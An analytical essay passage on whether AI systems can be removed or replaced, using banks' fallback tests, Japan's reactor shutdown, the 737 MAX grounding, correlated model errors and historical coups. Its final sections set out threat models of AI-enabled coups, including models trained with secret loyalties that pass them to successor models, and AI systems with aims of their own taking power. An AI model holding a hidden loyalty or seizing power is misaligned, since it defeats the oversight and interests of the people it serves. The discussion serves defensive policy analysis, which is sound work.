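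People are the fallback least likely to fail at the same time as the models. An organisation can have staff do a small share of the work by hand every day, which slows their loss of skill and gives beginners a chance to learn. That share has to include difficult cases. If the bank's model handles every complicated payment, the clerks won't be ready to take those over. Choosing the clerks' cases at random avoids this and lets the bank compare their decisions with the model's. The main expense is wages for work that a machine could do more cheaply.

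### A replacement before appointment or before removal

Under Germany's constitution, parliament can dismiss a chancellor by a vote of no confidence only if a majority of its members elects a successor in the same vote. The rule was designed to avoid a weakness of the Weimar Republic, where parties could unite to bring down a government without agreeing on who should govern next.

This constructive vote of no confidence has removed one chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, whom Helmut Kohl replaced in 1982. An attempt to replace Willy Brandt in 1972 failed by two votes. When Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, parties outside his government held most seats in parliament but had no shared candidate. Scholz lost a confidence vote he had called himself, which led to an early election, and stayed in office until May 2025.

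The rule protects the country from having nobody in charge, but it also protects the incumbent. A chancellor can survive by keeping opponents divided, even if most of them want a change. The equivalent for an AI system would be a law against shutting it down until a substitute was running. Suppose the bank is certain that its screening model is compromised, and that keeping it costs £1 million a month more than having no model. Waiting fourteen months for a replacement would then cost the bank £14 million. The law would also give the model's supplier a reason to find fault with every possible successor.

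A different rule is to secure the replacement before giving anyone the role. An airline puts two pilots on an airliner before take-off, so the first officer can take the controls at once if the captain collapses. Nobody has to leave an unfit captain in charge for lack of a replacement. The airline pays for the second pilot on every flight, including the many when one would have been enough.

If organisations applied this rule too strictly, they would have to reject useful systems that have no equal. For example, a program might detect a cancer that no doctor can see, and no replacement could do as well. A hospital could still adopt the program if it had a fallback that kept D low enough for the danger it feared, which is easier than finding a full replacement.

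The European act leans towards securing a replacement first. Firms have to consider substitutes before they sign a contract and keep an exit plan afterwards, though they may still choose a supplier that is hard to replace. The American AI Kill Switch Act would not require a backup before an emergency shutdown. If lawmakers added that requirement to protect hospitals and payment systems, they would give the most protection from shutdown to the models that are hardest to replace.

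### What guidance asks of banks

In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds used AI. APRA (2026) reported that some relied heavily on one supplier for many purposes, and that few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI supplier. It expects "credible fallback processes" wherever AI supports critical operations and wants firms to consider failures that affect many of them at once, but it doesn't specify a test.

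American guidance is more limited. The standard that bank regulators issued in 2011 included planning for the end of a bank's relationship with a model's supplier, according to a summary by IBM. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with nonbinding guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks therefore have to work out for themselves how to plan for losing these systems, which have spread faster than other models.

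Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, come closest to the argument about what is lost when a system is removed. They say that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't disable a failing system because essential work would stop with it. They advise banks to decide beforehand whether they would continue by hand, with simple rules, with a reduced service or with another system, and then to test the fallback. They also recommend checking contracts, since often only the supplier can take a model offline. Duffus and May both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks.

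Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 230 American banking professionals about where their institutions were least prepared for AI risks. About 34% chose procedures for shutting down a model, and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The American Banker headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, adds these figures together and overstates the result, because a bank can have a shutdown procedure and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations. In the article, Sultan Meghji, a former official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns that stopping a fraud-screening system without a fallback would itself be an incident. He recommends graduated controls, in which a bank slows the system down, restricts it and puts a person in charge of its decisions before stopping it.

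### A withdrawal test

A bank can combine these methods in a test that removes the model for a limited time, as in this illustrative example. The bank first decides how much suspicion should be enough to act on. If it fears a harm of £100 million and wants to be able to act on a 20% suspicion, D must be no more than £20 million. The bank estimates that its second supplier and its clerks have brought D down to £16 million, which is within the limit.

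| Stage | What the bank switches off | How long | What it measures | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Nothing. Clerks and simple rules screen copies of old payments | One week | Share of planted frauds they catch | At least 70% |
| Partial withdrawal | The model's access to a random tenth of payments | One month | Extra fraud, delays, wrongly blocked payments and overtime | D stays at or below £20 million |
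| Full withdrawal | All access, including the login credentials of every program that uses the model | One working day, without warning to staff | Time until the last request stops, unexpected failures and unscreened payments | Requests stop within 30 minutes, no essential service fails, and staff clear the backlog in two days |
| Trial switch | The model's role in one small service, which moves to the second supplier | Until the new model has approval | Time and money spent | No more than the six months and £4 million in the plan |

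Planted frauds are necessary because real ones are rare and a few large cases account for much of the loss, so a month with little fraud is weak evidence that the fallback works. If staff catch 150 of 200 planted cases, the measured rate is 75%, and the true rate for similar cases is probably between 69% and 81%. The planted cases should include types that the model is good at catching, or the test will make the fallback look better than it is.

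During the partial withdrawal, an isolated copy of the model screens the same payments as the clerks. The clerks can't see its answers, but a small safety team can, and steps in if a very large fraud is about to go through. The bank counts each fraud the team stops as a loss the fallback would have allowed. It also investigates payments that the clerks stopped but the model would have passed, since these may reveal a fault in the model.

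Suppose the month costs the bank an extra £300,000 for a tenth of its payments. The loss for all of them would then be about £3 million a month, rather than the £2 million in the plan. D is therefore £22 million (4 + 3 × 6), and the bank fails the test. It could pass by training the clerks until they were as good as the plan assumed, or by shortening the switch to the second supplier from six months to five, which would lower D to £19 million.

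The full day is necessary because a team that can screen a tenth of the payments may not be able to screen them all. The day should come without warning, since a real withdrawal may happen that way and managers who know the date will bring in extra staff. Staff may set difficult payments aside until the model comes back, so the bank should count those payments as unscreened. A single day still can't show how tired the clerks would be in the sixth week.

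A hospital would have to change the test's design, because it can't let patients come to harm to measure a loss. Suppose it uses AI to warn nurses that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It could hide the warnings from one ward's regular staff and show them to a separate nurse, who would step in after a short delay that doctors had agreed was safe. The hospital would measure how often the regular staff recognised the problem first. It would start with a few patients and extra staff, and stop the test if the separate nurse had to step in more often than expected.

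Passing these tests would prepare the bank to lose one model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the means to halt all frontier AI development before they need it, and they list a suitable emergency response plan as an open question. To prepare for a halt that also took existing models out of use, the bank could repeat the full day with every outside AI model switched off. The second supplier could not help in such a halt, and nobody could say how long it would last, so the six-month figure for T would no longer apply. The bank would have to estimate how many weeks its clerks and simple rules could keep payments moving.

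## When replacement is unnecessary, and when it is not enough

Halting every outside AI model would be a class removal, much like Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after March 2011. The country's 54 reactors had supplied between 27% and 30% of its electricity, and no replacement was ready, yet all of them were off within fourteen months. If the strong claim about replaceability were true, this would have been impossible in practice.

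### Japan without its reactors

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant and stopped about 10 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at once, according to *Japan* (2015), a profile by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Most reactors elsewhere kept running. But every reactor had to stop for inspection after 13 months, and the government now required a computer-simulated stress test before a restart. Operators also needed the consent of local governments, which had become very hard to get. The reactors stopped one after another as their inspections fell due, and stayed off. EIA's *Japan's fossil-fueled generation remains high because of continuing nuclear plant outages* (2013) dates the last of these shutdowns to 5 May 2012. Two reactors at Ohi restarted that July to supply the Osaka region, which faced the summer's worst shortage. They stopped again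 in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power until August 2015.

Officials could keep reactors off by withholding permission to restart, so nobody had to order the whole fleet to shut down, and the utilities had months to find fuel. The main exception was the Hamaoka plant, in an area where seismologists expected a major earthquake. In May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked its owner to shut it down. He had no legal power to require it, but the company complied within days.

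Fossil fuels supplied 90% of Japan's electricity in 2012, and nuclear power supplied 2%. Coal plants were already running near full load, so utilities had to import large volumes of liquefied natural gas, according to EIA. They also burned about 105,000 more barrels of oil a day in 2012 than in 2011. Spending on imported fossil fuels rose by around 58% in the three years after the accident, and Japan's trade balance went from a $65 billion surplus in 2010 to a $112 billion deficit in 2013. High oil prices and a weaker yen partly explain both changes.

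Imported fuel alone could not have met Tokyo's demand for electricity in the first summer. The earthquake had damaged non-nuclear power stations too, and the city had rolling blackouts for two weeks in March. The government expected supply to fall 7% short of peak summer demand in the Tokyo area and 10% short in Tohoku, to the north. It ordered large customers in both areas to use 15% less electricity during working hours than the year before, with fines of up to a million yen (about $12,000), and asked everyone else to save what they could. TEPCO's *The breakdown of electricity consumption on the date with the peak demand* (2011) shows that Tokyo's peak demand fell 18%, from 60.0 gigawatts in 2010 to 49.2 in 2011, although the 2011 peak came on a slightly hotter day.

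Kimura and Nishio, in *Saving Electricity in a Hurry*, surveyed firms about how they had cut their electricity use. Large factories made about 40% of their savings by generating more of their own power and another 30% by working at other hours. This cost large industrial customers an average of 15 million yen each, and 61% of them reported harm to their business. Shops and offices mostly cut lighting and air-conditioning. Offices took out about a quarter of their lamps, and few found this a serious inconvenience, which suggests that they had been overlit. An estimate of the loss based only on electricity use would have included a lot of lighting that nobody needed.

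Prices barely moved in 2011, so people made those first savings for other reasons. Tokyo's utility raised its rates by 17% for businesses in April 2012 and by 8% for households that September. EIA reports that average retail prices rose in each fiscal year from 2011 to 2014.

### Deaths from saving electricity

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021) that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large Japanese cities between 2011 and 2014. People heated their homes less, and more of them died in very cold weather. The cities held a little over a quarter of Japan's population, so the national total was probably higher.

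*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studied the government's energy-saving campaigns instead of prices. It compared regions and years with different saving targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, mainly on extremely hot days, because people used less air-conditioning. The news service Context gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year, mostly among the elderly. The two studies concern different seasons and reasons for saving, so neither confirms the other's figure. The campaigns were partly a response to the loss of other power stations, so some of those deaths might have occurred even if every undamaged reactor had kept running.

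These deaths are part of Japan's removal cost, D, along with the fuel bill. The benefit of the shutdown is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many later accidents the shutdown might have prevented, and nobody can count those. Neidell and his co-authors point out that more people died from the higher prices than from the accident, but the shutdown came too late to prevent that accident, so this comparison doesn't measure its benefit.

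### What Japan used instead

Japan refutes the strong claim if a replacement has to be something that can be named in advance. In the spring of 2011 officials were forecasting a shortage, and they could not have named anything that would cover it. A defender of the claim could answer that Japan did have a replacement, made up of spare capacity at gas and oil plants, a world market in fuel, factory generators, and people willing to sit in warm offices. That is a fair description of what happened, but if anything that lets people get by counts as a replacement, then every country that survives a shutdown must have had one. To be worth testing, the claim has to specify beforehand what counts.

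The Japanese case is consistent with the weak claim, that things are removed later or less often when more would be lost. Officials made their one exception in the region shortest of power. They also never had to make a single decision to give up nearly a third of the country's electricity, because the inspections split that decision into dozens of smaller ones. This suggests a use for permissions that expire. If a hospital's licence to use an AI system lapsed every year unless renewed, a regulator with doubts could delay the renewal, and the hospital would know months ahead that it might have to manage without the system.

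Replacing Japan's reactors with imported fuel created a new dependence on that fuel. It made the reactors easier to give up, but only while the fuel was affordable. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa this year to help meet demand during a global oil crisis. It was the fifteenth reactor to return to service since 2011, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

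### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software meant to keep the nose from rising too far had acted on data from a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An FAA analysis, which became public a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet might have around 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

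A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and other countries soon followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and did not let it fly again for 20 months.

Airlines had no spare fleet to replace the 387 or so MAX aircraft they had to park, so they kept older jets flying for longer, leased others and cancelled flights. Most passengers lost little, because the MAX was a small part of the world's fleet and other aircraft could fly the same routes. Like Japan's, this was a partial replacement found under pressure, but it was much easier to find. Because a substitute existed, the case does not affect the strong claim.

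The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX fits the weak claim less well than one might expect. Chinese airlines flew more of these aircraft than any other country's airlines, yet China was the first to ground them. The United States had fewer in service and was among the last. One explanation is that the United States also had Boeing to consider, so the number of aircraft in use understated what it stood to lose. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, which may have made its decision easier. After two similar crashes in five months, suspicion was so high that a moderate difference in D should hardly have mattered. Such a difference mattered more after the first crash, when the FAA had evidence of a serious danger and chose to wait for the fix.

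### A replacement with the same fault

An airline that parked a MAX and flew an older 737 got rid of the fault, because the older aircraft did not have the software. A company that replaces one AI model with another can't be sure of this. Suppose the replacement has the same fault with probability s. Removal then prevents only a share 1 − s of the expected harm, so it pays only when

p > D / ((1 − s)H)

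In the earlier example, the bank had a second supplier, so it could act on a 16% suspicion that its fraud-screening model was compromised. If the chance s that the second supplier's model shares the fault is 50%, the bank needs a 32% suspicion. If s is above 84%, switching to that model is not worthwhile even if the bank is certain that its own model is compromised.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring s in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the multiple-choice questions that both language models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

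The value of s should be lower than these figures, because the second model will correctly answer some of the questions the first got wrong. If it fails on half of them, and gives the first model's wrong answer in 60% of those failures, s is 0.3. The bank's threshold would then rise from 16% to about 23%, which is a real but tolerable loss.

Switching to another company's model may help less than a buyer would hope. On the first leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, whereas the figure rose to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, by contrast, coming from the same company added 7 points and sharing an underlying architecture added another 8, while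 higher accuracy in both models added only 5. On both leaderboards, the best models made more similar mistakes than the rest, and customers are most likely to be choosing between those models.

A model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related. A customer who bought both to guard against each other's mistakes would have had almost no protection.

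Errors in the tests may create some of this agreement. If the answer key is wrong on a question, every good model will be marked as making the same mistake, which would also make the more accurate models look more alike. Kim and colleagues found a similar correlation when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, but they used human ratings as the correct answers, and those can be wrong too.

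Kim and colleagues also describe a study by Goel and others, which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes even after adjusting for accuracy. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. On some of these questions every model chose the same wrong answer, while on others the answers were spread almost as widely as random guesses. All of these models are older than the ones now on sale. If the trend has continued, today's best models share more of their errors, though they also make fewer.

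Whether a replacement is likely to have the same problem depends on why the owner wants the first model gone. If a criminal group bribed one developer's staff to plant a weakness, a rival's separately trained model should not have it. But a weakness that comes from text both developers trained on could easily be in both models. An ability that both developers wanted their models to have could easily be in both too. Anthropic found this when it tested other models for the behaviour that had led to the withdrawal of Fable 5.

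The bank should test the replacement before relying on it, but another AI model may be a poor judge of its answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It would be better to test the new model on old payments whose outcomes the bank already knows.

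### Competing suppliers and shared dependence

Competition among AI suppliers makes each one easier to leave. It also makes AI cheaper and better, so customers use AI for more of their work. But competition also gives customers a reason to stop paying people as a fallback. An insurer that can change models in two weeks may see little point in keeping a staff of claims clerks. The following figures are invented, but the trend they show is plausible.

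| | First year, one supplier | Fifth year, three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that AI handles | 30% | 90% |
| Monthly loss with no AI | £1 million | £6 million |
| Changing supplier | £2 million and 12 months | £1 million and half a month |
| Going back to people | £2 million and 12 months | £6 million and 24 months |
| D for losing one supplier | £14 million | £4 million |
| D for losing every supplier | £14 million | £150 million |

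The insurer could now remove one model on a slight suspicion, but an order to stop using AI altogether would cost it more than ten times as much as before. A regulator who asked only whether the insurer could leave its supplier would miss the higher cost and conclude that the insurer had become much safer. Nobody at the insurer made a mistake. Each year it chose the cheaper way to do the work and had a tested plan for replacing its supplier.

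Similarly, before 2011 a Japanese utility could take any one nuclear reactor out of service for months because the others kept running. The ease of replacing one reactor did not show what the country would need when it lost all of them.

The people affected by a decision may feel the effects of shared dependence before the companies do. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from those available, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak and would have struggled with human recruiters too, so the gap overstates the effect of shared errors. But an applicant whom the models misjudge can't avoid the problem by applying to another firm, even though every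 firm is free to change its model.

Competition still has advantages. Most faults will probably be specific to one model or one company, and for those it is enough to remove the affected models. With several suppliers, a government can also stop the most capable models and leave weaker ones running, which loses much less than a complete halt. These advantages are a good reason to want more suppliers, but they don't justify letting the clerks go, because the clerks are the only part of the insurer's plan that still works when every model is under suspicion.

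### People a ruler cannot replace

Increasing replaceability may not always be desirable, even where the tradeoffs otherwise seem reasonable, because a person who is hard to replace can refuse orders that should be refused.

In March 1920 a brigade of right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, the new head of government. The elected ministers fled. But senior officials refused to carry out Kapp's instructions, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off Berlin's electricity. He gave up after four days. His soldiers could not do the work of the people who normally ran the ministries.

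Refusal fails when the ruler can find someone else to carry out the order. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, declined to lead it into Beijing against protesters. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in. His refusal protected nobody because one general is easy to replace. If most of the army's commanders had joined him, the leadership could not have replaced them all in time. Officers can therefore check a ruler by refusing together, since a government can dismiss any one officer but needs most of them to obey.

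A government's dependence on soldiers it can't replace is an unreliable check on its power. Many soldiers do fire on crowds when ordered to. An army that a government can't replace can also overthrow it, and most coups have depended on this. People who can't be replaced may use the power this gives them either for or against the law.

### Coups with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview, starts with how people stage coups without AI. A plotter has traditionally needed soldiers to take the key buildings and officials to run the country afterwards, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. If everyone who learns of a plot has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a plot involving 50 people would stay secret about 8% of the time, and one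 involving five people about 77% of the time. If AI could do the work of the other 45, the plot would be about ten times as likely to stay secret.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone while working for one person, and the model might pass that loyalty on to the successors it helped build. Or a small group could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. None of these scenarios requires an AI system to seek power for itself. They also differ from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone plotting to take it.

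The proposed remedies follow from these routes. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties. Governments would spread access to the strongest systems among several bodies so that none had exclusive access.

AI would have to replace a great many people before a ruler could do without them, so a fully automated seizure of power looks distant. Software can draft decrees and analyse intercepted calls, but someone has to guard the prisons, repair the vehicles and keep the power stations running, as Kapp discovered. A partly automated seizure looks less distant, because a plotter who already has a few loyal battalions needs AI only for the work that nobody else will do.

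Another objection is that the defenders would have AI too. Courts, legislatures, loyal army units and rival companies could use it to detect and resist a plot. This is probably the best protection available, but it depends on how far the plotters' AI is ahead of everyone else's. A lead of a few weeks might not help the plotters much, while exclusive use of much stronger models could be decisive. The defenders' systems must also be free of the same hidden loyalty, and they might not be if they came from the same developer.

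A comment on *AI-enabled coups* raises a problem for the plotter. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. An attempted coup would therefore make it easier for AI systems with aims of their own to take power instead. A ruler who had replaced his army with machines would have nobody left to help him switch them off. That danger ought to deter a careful plotter, but it may not, because people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death.

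### Machines that refuse

AI systems could in principle be a better check than people. A developer could train every copy of a model to refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, while human soldiers vary and many obey. Such a refusal need not conflict with corrigibility, because a model can refuse to do something without resisting being stopped. A soldier can put down his rifle and let the military police take him away, and a model could likewise decline to help with a coup and still let its owners shut it down.

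But if the plotters can shut down the model that refused and retrain it, or load another that obeys, its refusal achieves no more than Xu's did. A model's refusal protects people only if whoever gave the order can't quickly replace the model. That would require controls outside the model, such as a rule that nobody can change a military system's training unless a second body, which does not answer to the same person, agrees. Such a rule deliberately makes the model harder to remove, so it would also slow down an honest official trying to replace a dangerously faulty model.

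Because of the two risks, stopping a military AI system and replacing it should follow different rules. Stopping it should be quick and need few approvals, because a stopped system can't take part in a coup. Replacing it should be slower and need several approvals. An honest government would lose some military strength while it waited for the replacement, but it could limit that loss by keeping enough human soldiers to fill the gap.

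Even a power that only stops things can help a plotter if it applies to other people's systems. An official who can order any AI model in the country to shut down could use that power against the models that a court, a newspaper or a rival agency was using to investigate him. But in a real emergency there may be no time to ask anyone else first, so a law could let such an order take effect at once and lapse after three days unless a court confirmed it. A dangerous model would still stop within minutes, and an official who had switched off his opponents' systems would have to justify the order to a judge within three days to keep them off.
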